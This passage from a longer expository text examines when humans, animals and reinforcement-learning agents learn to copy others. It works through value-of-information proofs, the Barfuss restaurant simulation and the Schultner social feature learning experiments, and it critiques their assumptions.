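| Julia stays seated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Julia ignores Anne, she has to choose the same row every time. The better row is staying seated, which is worth 0. If she watches Anne, she can choose the better entry in each column by getting up when Anne does and staying seated otherwise, which is worth 0.82.

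Choosing the best entry in each column can never be worse than choosing one row for all of them. If $g(k,j)$ is the entry for action $j$ when the observer sees $k$, then

$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$$

Free information never lowers the expected payoff of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change the decision. I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967, and according to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s.

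Skyrms also notes that the proof assumes that getting the information uses up nothing of value and doesn't change the situation. Lighting a match to check that it is dry, an example he takes from a film, breaks the second assumption. Copying can break both. Watching takes time, and if Julia waits to see whether Anne wins the only prize in a fairground machine, she may lose her own chance of winning it.

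The proof also assumes that the decision maker uses the information correctly. Julia can do so in the example because she knows how often Anne gets up for no reason. A beginner doesn't know this, and could just as easily start by sitting down whenever Anne gets up. So the proof shows that copying can increase payoffs, but not that anyone will learn to copy.

Borsa and colleagues relied on similar reasoning when they argued that seeing an expert cannot lower the best total reward available to a learner. Let $s$ be the part of the situation that the learner can influence, such as its own position, and $e$ what it sees of the expert. The policies $\pi(a \mid s, e)$, which choose an action $a$ using both, include every policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ that uses $s$ alone, so

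$$\max_{\pi(a \mid s,e)} V^{\pi} \;\ge\; \max_{\pi(a \mid s)} V^{\pi}$$

Here $V^{\pi}$ is the learner's expected discounted reward under policy $\pi$. The argument requires that the expert does not interfere and that its policy stays the same.

A learner with the same actions as the expert can repeat what the expert does, or it can use the expert's behaviour to work out which task it faces and then solve that task in its own way. In one of Borsa's tasks, the goal is in one of eight corners and only the expert knows which. A learner that checks the corners in a fixed order will check 4.5 on average, while one that follows the expert checks only one.

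### When the learner can see everything

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022) proved that copying cannot be learned if the learner sees everything that determines its rewards, the expert's behaviour does not affect those rewards, and the task is "tabular", meaning the learner keeps a separate value for each action in each situation.

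The proof is short. To learn to copy, the learner would have to find that an action is worth more when the expert does one thing than when it does another. But the learner already sees every feature that affects its reward, and the expert's behaviour adds nothing to them. If $s$ now stands for all those features, the true value of an action is the same whatever the expert does:

$$Q(s, e, a) = Q(s, a)$$

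Once the learner's values are accurate, it has no reason to consider the expert. This fits Borsa's finding that learners that could see the goal on a full map ended up performing equally well with or without an expert.

The conditions are restrictive, and the DeepMind team's own agents learned to copy in a task that did not meet two of them. The agents could not see the order in which they had to visit a set of goals, and they used a neural network, which treats similar situations alike instead of storing a separate value for each. The second difference alone can make copying worthwhile, because a learner can have all the information and still be unable to make full use of it. For example, a chess beginner who faces the same position as a grandmaster at the next board can see everything that matters, but would still do well to play the grandmaster's move, because no beginner has a separate,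 accurate value for every position.

The lemma also concerns only the policy that a learner ends up with. Before its values are accurate, a learner in a fully visible maze may reach the exit sooner by following an expert than by wandering, and so may follow the expert for a while. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, describe an artificial agent that went through such a phase. It first learned to follow an expert through a series of goals, then to remember the route after the expert had left. Eventually it found the right order by experimenting, and scored well with or without the expert. Agents trained without an expert never learned to experiment like this. This is not a counterexample to the lemma, because the order of the goals was hidden. But anyone who examined only the finished agent would conclude that it did not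 need to copy, and would miss that it had reached that stage by copying.

The lemma also doesn't rule out copying that loses the learner no reward. If two routes to the exit are equally short, the learner can always take the expert's. The children who kept copying unrewarded acts were in much the same position.

### A benefit that the learner never finds

Even if copying would increase a learner's reward, the learner may not discover it. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) explains why with an example. An agent must pick up a key, go through a door and reach a goal, and it gets a reward only at the goal. An expert opens the door in front of a beginner that has never reached the goal and would hardly ever open the door by chance.

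The beginner has just seen what it most needs to know. But if it is a model-free learner, every value it holds is 0 or close to it, and it has received no reward. With a learning rate of 0.2, the update is

0 + 0.2 × (0 − 0) = 0

and nothing changes. Ndousse and colleagues show that the same is true of learners that adjust the probabilities of their actions directly. Such a learner makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that comes after it, so when there is no reward there is no adjustment. In both cases, the demonstration can affect what the beginner does only after the beginner has obtained some reward itself.

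The problem largely disappears when a task has only two actions and each always brings a reward or a punishment, because the learner can then learn from every try.

### Two people and two restaurants

Barfuss, Tittel and Mann (2026) used a task of this kind in *Learning Together, Better, Faster* to study where social learning strategies come from. These strategies are regularities in when or whom an individual copies, such as copying the majority or copying the successful, and researchers have documented at least 25 of them. Evolutionary models usually treat the strategies as fixed rules, while rational choice models work out which behaviour would be best. Neither approach explains how an individual acquires a strategy during its life.

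One of their illustrations is a traveller who chooses between two restaurants each day, going by the menu and the smells from the kitchen. In a version for two people, Anne and Julia choose between restaurants A and B every evening. Each evening, the same restaurant is right for both of them, and it is equally likely to be A or B. Choosing it brings a reward of +1, and choosing the other, −1.

Each of them gets a private signal, strong or weak, for either A or B. The simulation draws it from a normal distribution centred on the correct restaurant, with the other restaurant one unit away. A draw nearer to A counts as a signal for A, and as a strong one if it is more than half a unit from A on the side away from B. The noise is the standard deviation of the distribution. When the noise is 1, the probabilities are as follows.

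| Signal | If A is right | If B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Strong A | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| Weak A | 0.383 | 0.242 |
| Weak B | 0.242 | 0.383 |
| Strong B | 0.067 | 0.309 |

A coin toss decides who chooses first. The first person has only her own signal, while the second also sees which restaurant the first picked. This resembles the first two turns of the economic model in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), in which a line of people choose one after another.

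Someone who eats alone does best to follow her own signal. It points the right way with probability 0.309 + 0.383, or 69.1% after rounding, so her average reward is 0.691 − 0.309, or about 0.383.

Now suppose Anne chooses first, and Julia, who has a weak signal for A, sees her choose B. A weak A signal is 0.383/0.242, or 1.58, times as likely when A is right as when B is right. Anne chooses B 69.1% of the time when B is right and 30.9% of the time when it is wrong, so her choice is 2.24 times as likely when B is right. This outweighs Julia's signal, so Julia will be right 58.6% of the time if she copies Anne and 41.4% if she doesn't. A *strong* A signal, however, is 4.6 times as likely when A is right, and Julia should then ignore Anne.

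This does not depend on the noise being exactly 1. Anne's choice of B means she had either a strong or a weak signal for B, and Julia can't tell which. So when the restaurants are equally likely to be right, another person's choice is always better evidence than a weak signal of one's own and worse than a strong one, although the difference becomes tiny when there is very little noise.

So Julia should copy Anne when her own signal is weak and otherwise go by her own signal. If A is right, she gets a strong signal for A with probability 0.309 and chooses correctly. With probability 0.625 her signal is weak, and she copies Anne, who is right 69.1% of the time. In total she is right

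0.309 + 0.625 × 0.691 = 0.740

or 74.0% of the time, for an average reward of 0.481. Anne gains nothing from going first, but they take turns at random, so each averages 0.432. That is about 13% more than either would get alone.

### How the learners adjust

Barfuss and colleagues then asked whether learners would find this strategy from their rewards. Their learners do not hold a value for each action. Instead, for everything a learner can observe, such as "weak A, and the other chose B", it has a probability of choosing each restaurant. The probabilities change by the rule

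$$X_{t+1}(a \mid o) \;\propto\; X_t(a \mid o)\, e^{\alpha F(a,o)}$$

where $X_t(a \mid o)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ on observing $o$, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate of 0.25. $F(a,o)$ measures how well the action has done. The symbol $\propto$ means that the learner then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The model-based and model-free learners differ only in $F$. For the model-based learner it is the average reward $R(a,o)$ for taking action $a$ on observing $o$, even if the learner hardly ever makes that observation or takes that action. The learner behaves as if it had a perfect picture of its surroundings and could work the average out. For the model-free learner, experience limits the adjustment:

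$$F(a,o) = P(o)\, X_t(a \mid o)\, R(a,o)$$

$P(o)$ is how often the learner makes the observation, so an action counts for less if the learner rarely has the chance to take it or rarely takes it.

Suppose a diner eats alone, gets a weak signal for A and is still equally likely to choose either restaurant. A is right 61.3% of the time after such a signal, so the average reward is 0.226 for A and −0.226 for B. After one update, the model-based learner chooses A with probability 52.8%. The model-free learner gets this signal on only 31% of evenings and then chooses each restaurant half the time, so its probability of choosing A rises to 50.4%.

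Neither version of the rule has a term for copying or favours doing what Anne did over doing the opposite. Seeing Anne go to B changes only which observation Julia is making.

Julia also has no expert to copy, because she and Anne both start with random strategies and learn at the same time. Anne's policy therefore keeps changing, contrary to what Borsa's argument assumes. At first Anne's choices are no better than chance, so Julia should ignore them. When the noise is 1, Anne's choice becomes better evidence than Julia's weak signal only once Anne is right more than 61.3% of the time. Until then, Julia learns from her rewards to follow her own weak signals, and she later has to unlearn this.

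### Copying when uncertain

When the two restaurants were equally likely to be right, both kinds of learner learned to copy when their own signal was weak and contradicted the other agent's choice, and to follow their own signal when it was strong. Barfuss and colleagues call this strategy "copy-when-uncertain". It appeared unless there was very little noise, in which case strong signals almost never occurred and copying on a weak signal had almost no advantage.

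In pairs, both kinds of learner reached the same final rewards, which were never lower than a solitary learner's and up to 14% higher. The gain was largest at a noise level of about 1.4. With less noise, learners do well enough on their own, and with much more, the other learner's choice is hardly better than a guess.

Barfuss and colleagues had designed the task as the simplest one in which copying when uncertain could emerge, and were surprised by what happened when one state was likelier than the other. If A is the right restaurant on 58% of evenings, the learners' strategies depend on the noise:

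| Noise | Whoever chooses first | Whoever chooses second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 to 0.78 | Follows her own signal | Copies a choice of A if her own signal is weak |
| 0.78 to 1.22 | Follows her own signal | Copies either choice if her own signal is weak |
| 1.22 to 1.98 | Ignores weak signals for B | Copies either choice if her own signal is weak |
| 1.98 to 2.68 | Ignores weak signals for B | Always copies a choice of A, and copies a choice of B if her own signal is weak |
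| 2.68 to 3.11 | Ignores weak signals for B | Always copies a choice of A, but otherwise follows her own signal |
| Above 3.11 | Always chooses A | Gains nothing from the other's choice |

We can check the first change of strategy with the same arithmetic. At a noise of 0.6, a weak signal for A favours A by a factor of 3.04, and the fact that A is more often right favours it by a further 58/42, or 1.38. The combined factor of 4.2 is slightly larger than the factor of 3.94 in favour of B from seeing Anne choose B. At a noise of 1, the combined factor for A is 2.19 and the factor for B is 2.24, so Julia should copy Anne. The switch should come at a noise of about 0.78. The learners switched there too, using only their rewards and without knowing the probabilities.

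The benefit of copying also depends on how the other person chooses. When Anne starts to ignore weak signals for B, she sometimes goes to A without having had a signal for A, so Julia learns less from her choice and the gain from learning together falls. Once Anne always goes to A, Julia learns nothing from her choice, and the gain is zero.

Ha and Jeong (2022), in *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, report a similar result in a more complex task, where an agent learned to copy common and successful neighbours. But they trained the agent to maximise the overall payoff, so the study does not test whether copying can be learned from an individual's own payoffs.

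Bumblebees also seem to copy when they are uncertain. In *Copy-when-uncertain*, Smolla, Alem and colleagues (2016) found that foraging bees relied more on social information when rewards were highly variable. But the bees did not use non-social cues under the same conditions, whereas the simulated learners in the restaurant task would have used any cue that was as accurate as the other person's choice. So, unlike those learners, the bees may have started the experiment with an inborn interest in other bees, or may have learned earlier in life that other bees are good guides.

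### How quickly they learned

Learning slowed sharply near the points where the best strategy changed. When A is right on 58% of evenings and the noise is 1, Julia does only slightly better to copy Anne on a weak signal for A. She is right 50.6% of the time if she copies and 49.4% if she doesn't. The difference in average reward is 0.024, compared with 0.344 when both restaurants are equally likely to be right, so her rewards favour the better choice about fourteen times less strongly. Because the difference is so small, learning slowly loses her little reward. Most learners obtained 98% of their final reward in about a tenth of the time they took to settle on a strategy.

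Away from these points, model-based learners settled about twice as fast in pairs as alone, while model-free learners settled about half as fast. Barfuss and colleagues suggest this may be one reason some animals evolved the ability to learn a model of the world. They also suggest that AI systems with such models would speed up learning in groups.

Those conclusions depend heavily on one design choice. In a pair, each round has two steps, one for each person's choice, and each person gets one reward per round. A solitary learner gets a reward at every step, so Barfuss and colleagues doubled the rewards for pairs to make the results comparable. This assumes, as they openly state, that time spent waiting and watching carries no penalty. But in the learning rule, doubling the rewards has exactly the same effect as doubling the learning rate, which by itself would make model-based pairs learn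 twice as fast.

The model-free result has a similar explanation. Each member of a pair chooses first in only a quarter of the steps, so she learns from each signal on its own a quarter as often as someone who always eats alone. Doubled rewards partly offset this, so she learns half as fast. Without the doubling, we would expect model-based learners to be about as fast in pairs as alone, and model-free learners about a quarter as fast.

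The 14% gain depends on the same assumption. At a noise of 1, where the gain is 13%, both people would earn more per hour alone if taking turns made each round more than 13% longer. Watching may well take less time than that when others are already in plain view, but an animal that has to stop feeding to watch could easily lose more.

Even the model-free pairs took about as long as solitary learners to reach most of a solitary learner's final reward. Having the other person's choice to consider did not slow them much, and they made their extra gains later. The number of steps can't be converted into evenings at a restaurant, because each step adjusts the learner by an exact average rather than by the result of one meal.

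### What the learners were given

Discovery is easier in the simulation than in life because the simulated learners use exact averages and so never have bad luck. A real beginner might copy Anne twice, have two bad dinners and give up. Barfuss and colleagues expect the main differences in speed to remain when learners rely on random experience, since these differences depend on the information each learner uses, but they have not tested this.

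The model-based learner gets even more help, because its averages already reflect how often Anne is right. It doesn't have to discover that she is worth watching and only has to change its choices accordingly, so the model-free learner is the better test of whether copying can be discovered. The model-free learner reached the same strategy, which is the strongest evidence here that a learner can come to copy with no reward or rule for copying.

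Barfuss and colleagues conclude that a learning rule needs nothing specifically social beyond the ability to observe social signals. Their simulation builds in that ability. Julia receives Anne's choice as one of two symbols, without having to notice Anne in a crowded street or work out that she has made a choice. Combined with Julia's own four signals, this gives her eight situations to learn about. If she could see the choices of ten people instead of one, there would be 4,096. A person would have to treat many of these alike, for instance by counting how many people went to each restaurant, and the simulation does not show how a person would learn to do that.

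Like the bumblebees that chose a flower colour, Julia avoids the correspondence problem, so the result supports learned copying of choices but not of movements. Lind and colleagues likewise suggest that animals may learn, rather than inherit, strategies such as copying successful individuals.

The example also assumes that the same restaurant is always right for both people. Barfuss and colleagues leave differing preferences to future work, but the example is easy to extend. If Anne's right restaurant is also Julia's on only some evenings, Anne's choice is weaker evidence for Julia. With a noise of 1 and both restaurants equally likely to be right, copying Anne when Julia's own signal is weak increases Julia's expected reward only if the same restaurant is right for both on more than about 80% of evenings. Between 20% and 80%, Julia should ignore Anne's choice. Below 20%, Julia would learn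 from her own rewards to choose the restaurant Anne did not whenever her own signal was weak.

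## Do people learn from their own payoffs whom to copy?

The simulated diners used exact averages of their rewards to learn when to copy each other. People get one noisy reward at a time, and they start with years of experience with other people. They also differ from one another in their social learning strategies: some follow majorities, some go by other people's payoffs, and some ignore others altogether.

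There are three main explanations of these strategies. Evolutionary models usually treat the strategies as fixed, inherited rules. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025) object in *Reward is enough for social learning* that such rules can't explain why people differ so much, why their copying changes with experience, or what someone does when the majority and the most successful person disagree. Another explanation is that people reason about what others know or want, and copy those whose choices are likely to suit them.

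The third explanation is that people learn copying strategies through ordinary reward learning, as Cecilia Heyes argued in 2016 and earlier with the psychologist John Pearce. On this account, people come to follow majorities if doing so has usually been rewarded. Heyes allowed for exceptions, arguing that some strategies are explicitly metacognitive, meaning that they depend on thinking about what people know (cited in Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023, *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*).

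The explanations predict different behavior when copying is no longer rewarded. Someone with a fixed rule keeps copying, and someone who learns from rewards gradually stops. Someone who reasons about others can stop as soon as she finds out that the person she was copying doesn't know the answer.

### Learning a weight for what others do

Heyes made her case in words. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström turned it into equations in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*. Their social feature learning model describes each option by its features, such as its colour and how many other people chose it. The learner holds a weight for each feature, and an option's value is the weighted sum:

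$$Q(a) = s_{\text{colour}}\,w_{\text{colour}} + s_{\text{others}}\,w_{\text{others}}$$

Here $s$ is how much of a feature the option has and $w$ is the weight. The learner then chooses by the exponential rule that Lind and colleagues also used, called softmax:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\beta}}$$

The smaller $\beta$ is, the more consistently the learner picks the best option. After the reward $R$ arrives, the learner corrects the weight of every feature of the chosen option by the same prediction error:

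$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,[R - Q(a)]\,s$$

The learner's own rewards determine whether another person's choice of an option counts for that option, against it or not at all. In value shaping, by contrast, the other person's choice automatically adds a bonus to the option.

Suppose Julia repeatedly chooses between a red and a blue square, and each time sees that 80% of other people chose one of them. The researchers subtract the average, 0.5, from each square's popularity, so the popular square scores 0.3 and the unpopular one −0.3. A square scores 1 for its own colour. All weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.2.

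| Trial | Most others chose | Julia chose | Reward | Value she expected | Error | New weight of red | New weight of others' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.060 |
| 2 | Red | Red | 1 | 0.218 | 0.782 | 0.356 | 0.107 |
| 3 | Red | Red | 0 | 0.388 | −0.388 | 0.279 | 0.084 |
| 4 | Blue | Red | 1 | 0.254 | 0.746 | 0.428 | 0.039 |

On the second trial, for example, Julia expects 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.218 from red. She gets 1, which is 0.782 more than she expected, so the weight of others' choices rises by 0.2 × 0.782 × 0.3, or 0.047. The weight falls on the third trial because the majority's choice paid nothing, and on the fourth because she did well by going against the majority. So she can learn about copying even from trials on which she didn't copy, whereas she could learn to value Anne's wins only on trials when she happened to do what Anne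 had done.

If Julia then faced two colours she had never seen, only popularity could guide her. With $\beta$ at 0.1, she would choose the popular colour 66% of the time after the second trial and 56% after the fourth. Her habit carries over because the weight belongs to popularity in general, not to the popularity of red. She avoids having to learn each new match from scratch, as Lind's simulated animals did, only because the researchers decided in advance to treat popularity as the same feature whatever the colour.

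The choice rule also makes Julia copy more when she is uncertain. Suppose the weight of others' choices has reached 0.15. If she knows neither of two colours, her chance of choosing one can rise from 29% when the majority favours the other to 71% when the majority favours it. If she already values that colour 0.5 more than the other, the same change raises her chance only from 98.4% to 99.7%. Barfuss's diners had to learn from their rewards to copy when their signals were weak, whereas Julia's tendency to copy more when uncertain follows from adding up the features. "Uncertain" has a narrower meaning than usual here, since Julia would copy just as readily if she knew from long experience that the colours were equally good.

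### Reversing the majority's influence

The researchers tested the model in six online experiments with 1,941 participants. In the first, 285 people made 50 choices between two colours, one of which paid 80% of the time and the other 20%. They saw computer-generated choices presented as those of 100 previous participants. About 80% of these supposed participants chose the better colour in one group and the worse colour in the other. Both groups learned to choose the better colour.

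They then chose between two new colours, each of which paid half the time. Nobody had experience of these colours on the first choice, so a preference for the popular one could only come from how they regarded majorities. Of those who had seen the majority do well, 92% followed it, compared with 30% of those who had seen it do badly. The difference shrank over the following trials, as expected, since following the majority no longer affected the reward.

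In the second experiment, 244 people saw what others had earned on average instead of what others had chosen. The researchers' regression estimates suggest that about 97% of participants chose the option that paid others more if others' payoffs had matched their own, and about 34% did if others' payoffs had been the reverse of their own. This is close to vicarious reinforcement, but participants had learned from their own rewards whether to choose or avoid the option that paid others more.

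In the third experiment, 362 people saw both others' choices and others' payoffs, only one of which predicted reward. They then chose between a popular option that paid others badly and an unpopular one that paid others well. Participants tended to follow the cue that had predicted reward. In social feature learning, the cue with the larger weight determines the choice, whereas a person with two fixed rules, one for copying majorities and one for copying the successful, would need a further rule to decide between them.

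With only two options, avoiding the majority is the same as following the minority. The fourth experiment therefore gave 353 people four options, which 65%, 15%, 15% and 5% of others had chosen. The participants then chose among four new options. Among those for whom popularity had predicted reward, 73% chose the most popular option and 10% chose the least popular. Among those for whom unpopularity had predicted reward, 14% chose the most popular option and 50% chose the least popular. This second group had evidently learned to seek out options that few people chose, not just to avoid the majority.

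The habit also carried over weakly to a different task. In the fifth experiment, 388 people went through the same training as in the first and then estimated how many animals had appeared on a screen. They then saw another person's estimate and could revise their own. Those who had learned that majorities were right moved a median of 36% of the way towards the other person's estimate, and those who had learned the opposite moved 27%. If the second group had fully transferred what they had learned, they should have moved away from the other estimate. Perhaps they saw no reason to think that people who chose colours badly would also be bad at counting animals.

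### Do social and non-social cues compete?

These five results show that people's own rewards change how they use social information, but not that the proposed mechanism causes the change. A participant could instead have reasoned that the others were bad at this game and done the opposite. The sixth experiment, with 309 people, is the best test of the mechanism.

If one prediction error corrects all the weights, each cue's weight depends on the other cues that predict the same reward. For example, if a learner chooses between two colours that are rewarded 80% and 20% of the time, with no information about others, the colours' weights settle near 0.8 and 0.2. If the learner also sees that 80% of others choose the better colour, the weight of others' choices rises to about 0.15 and explains part of the rewards. The colours' weights then settle near 0.75 and 0.25 instead, provided the learner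 tries both colours often enough.

Participants learned one pair of colours while seeing others' choices and another pair alone. They then chose between the two good colours and between the two bad ones, this time without seeing others' choices. As predicted, they preferred the good colour they had learned about alone (about 65% of the time for a typical participant) and the bad colour they had learned about while seeing others' choices (about 56%). Someone who kept a separate record of how often each colour paid would have had no preference in either case.

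This is good evidence that what people learn about others affects what they learn about colours. It is weaker evidence for a single mechanism, because people may have paid less attention to the colours when something else was on the screen, which would also have moved both weights towards the middle. The effect for the bad colours was also small, and the preregistered plan didn't specify comparing the two pairs separately.

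### How well the rival models did

The researchers also compared their model, social feature learning, with decision biasing, in which how much people rely on others stays constant, and with value shaping. It described most participants best in all six experiments. With settings estimated from the first experiment alone, it also gave the best overall predictions for the other five.

But neither rival model, as tested, allowed the influence of others to become negative, so neither could produce the preference for the minority that most participants in one group of the first experiment showed. Najar and colleagues had found that value shaping fitted some of their data better once they allowed a negative bonus. The researchers had also dropped versions of the fixed-rule model that included learning, explaining in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File* that they wanted to focus on models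 with a strong theoretical rationale. They didn't test a model of someone who reasons about how competent the others are.

A good fit is also limited evidence for social feature learning, because the model can fit data that other models generate. The supplement to *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* describes a check with 2,000 simulated participants from each of three models. When the version of social feature learning with an adjustable starting weight fitted best, there was only about a 41% chance that it had generated the data, compared with 33% for a random guess among the three. The reversal in participants' choices is more persuasive than this statistical comparison, because a rule that never changes can't lead two randomly assigned groups to treat the same majority in opposite ways.

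### Strategies in simulated populations

The researchers simulated groups of 100 learners choosing between two options. The learners began with no history, every weight at 0 and no inherited traits. Some simulations showed them others' ages or total reward so far, in addition to others' choices and payoffs. Learners came to copy the majority, choices that gave others high payoffs, older individuals, and individuals with a record of success. The researchers compare copying successful individuals to prestige bias, the tendency to copy people of high standing.

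How strongly they did so depended on their surroundings:

| Change in surroundings | Effect on what learners relied on |
|---|---|
| Payoffs of the options change more often | Less on others' choices, age and past success, more on others' current payoffs |
| Individuals move between groups more often | More on others' choices and payoffs, less on age |
| Some options are deadly | More on others' choices, less on past success |
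| Individuals who choose the same option share its reward | Less on all four |

Older individuals are poor guides after a change because what they learned is out of date. Evolutionary models had already predicted many of these patterns, but only after many generations of selection, whereas these learners developed them within one lifetime. Two learners with identical settings in the same surroundings could still end up with quite different weights because one was lucky when following the majority.

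The result for deadly options is harder to interpret because an individual that dies learns nothing from its mistake, and the simulation replaced it with a beginner. Some of the increase in copying may therefore have come from copiers surviving longer, which would be a form of selection.

Wataru Toyokawa, who reviewed the paper, asked why learners that had to share rewards didn't come to prefer the minority's choice. The researchers replied that smaller rewards produce smaller weights. The learners also spread out until the options were about equally popular, which left no minority to follow.

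### The preference people started with

The journal rejected the paper in August 2024 but reconsidered after the researchers appealed. They added the third and fourth experiments in response to the reviewers. One reviewer thought the researchers were close to claiming that people learn all their strategies from rewards, with none built in, and objected that children seem to learn from others before any reward has taught them to. The researchers answered that their model allows for inborn biases, both in the starting weights and in how people process social cues, which rewards then refine.

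They needed this answer because participants in the first experiment already preferred to follow the majority. Without that preference, the two groups should have been mirror images. Since 92% followed the majority in one group, 8% should have done so in the other, but 30% did. In log-odds, the scale on which the softmax rule adds influences, the first group was 2.45 in favour of the majority and the second 0.87 against it. If training affected both groups equally strongly, it accounts for 1.66, and the remaining 0.79 is the initial preference, which by itself would lead 69% of people to follow the majority. This division is rough because it treats each group as one average person, but it suggests that 50 trials of training had about twice the effect of the initial preference.

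Adults could have acquired that preference from earlier rewards or been born with it. The starting weights varied greatly between participants. The researchers consider this consistent with different learning histories, but it is equally consistent with inherited differences. *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* reports a conformity experiment in which learning during the task could not explain participants' strategies, because of when they received feedback on their performance. They may have learned the strategies earlier in life, but the experiment can't show that they did.

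Another reviewer asked how much the theory was meant to explain. People are too optimistic about the quality of advice, for example, and they revise their opinions of bad people more readily than those of good people. It isn't obvious that one learning rule for all cues would produce either tendency. The reviewer also raised Heyes's exception for learning from people who know more. In reply, the researchers limited their claim to how people select among visible cues. They suggested that people could describe their weights to others, as when someone recommends choosing busy restaurants. That would explain how advice about copying spreads, but not how someone works out who knows the answer.

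### Working out who has found something

Hawkins, Berdahl and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable*, studied a case in which nobody could see anyone else's success. In their example, a student in a food court sees people linger at one stall and leave others quickly. She concludes that that stall's food is good, because people stay where they like the food.

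In their main experiment, 682 people played an online game alone or in groups of up to six. Each player steered a marker around an arena and was rewarded while inside a hidden, slowly drifting spot. Players could see where the others were but not whether they were being rewarded. Simulated players that ignored one another scored about 0.15 at every group size. Those that moved towards the centre of the group, or copied someone at random, stayed below 0.2 in groups of up to six. Only simulated players that inferred that a stationary player was probably being rewarded did much better, passing 0.2 in groups of three. The human players averaged 0.17 alone and 0.23 in groups of six.

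Hawkins and colleagues didn't simulate a player who learns from her own rewards that stationary players are worth joining. People had five minutes to learn this, and scores differed less between group sizes in the first half than in the second. The researchers attribute this pattern to practice with the controls, but we would also expect it if people were learning whom to follow.

Their second experiment gave people much less chance to learn. Twenty-eight participants practised alone and then played with four computer-controlled players. The participants headed for players that had stopped, but only while they weren't getting rewards themselves. They had never seen another player in the game before and got almost no rewards in these rounds, so they can hardly have learned to do this from the game. But the sample was small, and too small for a proper comparison with rounds in which the other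 players were invisible.

In a third experiment, new controls meant that successful players spun on the spot instead of stopping, and people again tended to score higher in larger groups. A fixed rule to follow anyone who stops would have been useless in this experiment. Hawkins and colleagues argue that people can work out what success looks like in a new setting by imagining how someone who found a reward would act. Each player had also stopped or spun while earning rewards, and may have recognised the same behaviour in others.

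### Choosing someone who wants the same things

Even an expert may be a bad person to copy if her preferences differ from the copier's. A vegan gains little by ordering what a knowledgeable meat-eater orders. In the 2023 experiment by Taylor-Davies and colleagues, participants learned how many points each colour of gem was worth to them, then watched two simulated characters collect different colours. Later they could see which way each character went but not where the gems were. Participants followed the character who shared their preference on 126 of 144 occasions, or 87.5%. When all the gems were new and of unknown value, about 73% still followed that character.

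*A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2025) reports the first of these results again and extends the test to strangers. Participants watched reddish and bluish characters collect items, then chose which of two new characters to follow, one reddish and one bluish. When colour indicated who shared their preferences, 79% of their choices followed the more useful group. When it didn't, they showed no significant preference for either group. Among participants whose own avatar had the colour of the less useful group, 69% of choices still followed the more useful group, whereas a simple preference for people like themselves would have led them to follow the other one.

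Before the first of these choices, following a red or blue character had never earned participants anything. Social feature learning can't explain how they chose, because its weights change only after the learner's own choices and rewards. Taylor-Davies and colleagues explain these choices as rational inference about what members of each group want.

A simpler possibility, which the experiment did not test, is second-order conditioning, as in the bumblebees that copied flower choices. Participants who valued yellow items might have come to value red characters by seeing them reach yellow items, and then to value the hidden item that a red character approached. This would also explain why participants had no preference when both groups collected yellow items equally often. The experiment shows that people can choose whom to follow without first being rewarded for following that person, though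 they may not be reasoning about what that person wants.

Other people's preferences are often only partly like our own. In *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024) gave participants payoffs that were correlated with other people's but not identical. The model that best described their choices treated what happened to others as noisier evidence about their own payoffs than their own experience. This is a sensible way to learn from someone with slightly different tastes, but the model assumes this discount and doesn't explain how people acquired it.

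### Is reward enough?

Schultner and colleagues make a more modest argument in *Reward is enough for social learning* than its title suggests. They accept that people can reach the same strategy by inference. Someone might copy older people because doing so has brought rewards, or because she reasons that they have had longer to learn. Only someone who reasons this way can change her mind as soon as she discovers that an older expert has been cheating. But reasoning takes effort, and people may not attempt it when they face an anonymous crowd or an average of online reviews. Some evidence suggests that people switch between reward learning and inference depending on which is more useful.

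Schultner and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the social features for the learner. In the experiments too, the screen showed how popular each option was and little else. Outside the laboratory, a learner has to discover that popularity matters and that shoe colour, for example, doesn't. Schultner and colleagues suggest that a neural network could find the relevant features through experience, and that genes, earlier learning or teaching might direct people's attention to them. Much of what people attend to could therefore be built in, even if rewards set the weight they give to each feature.

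The rewards may come from people who want to be copied. Schultner and colleagues point out that a community may approve of people who listen to their elders even when the advice is poor. A young person who learns to copy her elders because of this approval is learning from her own rewards, but they are rewards for copying, like the food Baer and his colleagues gave children for imitating a trainer.

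The experiments are strong evidence that adults adjust whom they copy within minutes, according to their own payoffs. They can't show how these adults first came to copy anyone. The researchers say that finding out would take intensive studies of what children see others do in everyday life and what rewards follow.

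## Do artificial agents learn to copy when rewarded only for the task?

An artificial agent has no unrecorded past, whereas nobody can look up the rewards that taught a particular adult to trust majorities. Engineers choose the agent's reward and what it can see, and its network starts with random numbers, so it can't have learned to copy before the experiment began. If it learns to copy when no part of its reward depends on copying, the habit came from its own payoffs and from whatever the engineers supplied, which anyone can check in the code.

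The simulated diners who chose between two restaurants were also artificial learners, but each received the other's choice as one of two ready-made symbols. Other researchers have given agents a map or an image in which another agent is only a mark or a patch of colour, so the agents have to discover that this mark or patch is worth watching.

### Imitation learning as an engineering method

Most AI research on copying does not ask whether agents discover it. In imitation learning, as *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) explains, the main objective is to replicate an expert's behaviour. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, starts from a record of situations $s$ and the action $a_E$ that the expert took in each. Training then adjusts the learner's policy $\pi$ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

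$$L = -\log \pi(a_E \mid s)$$

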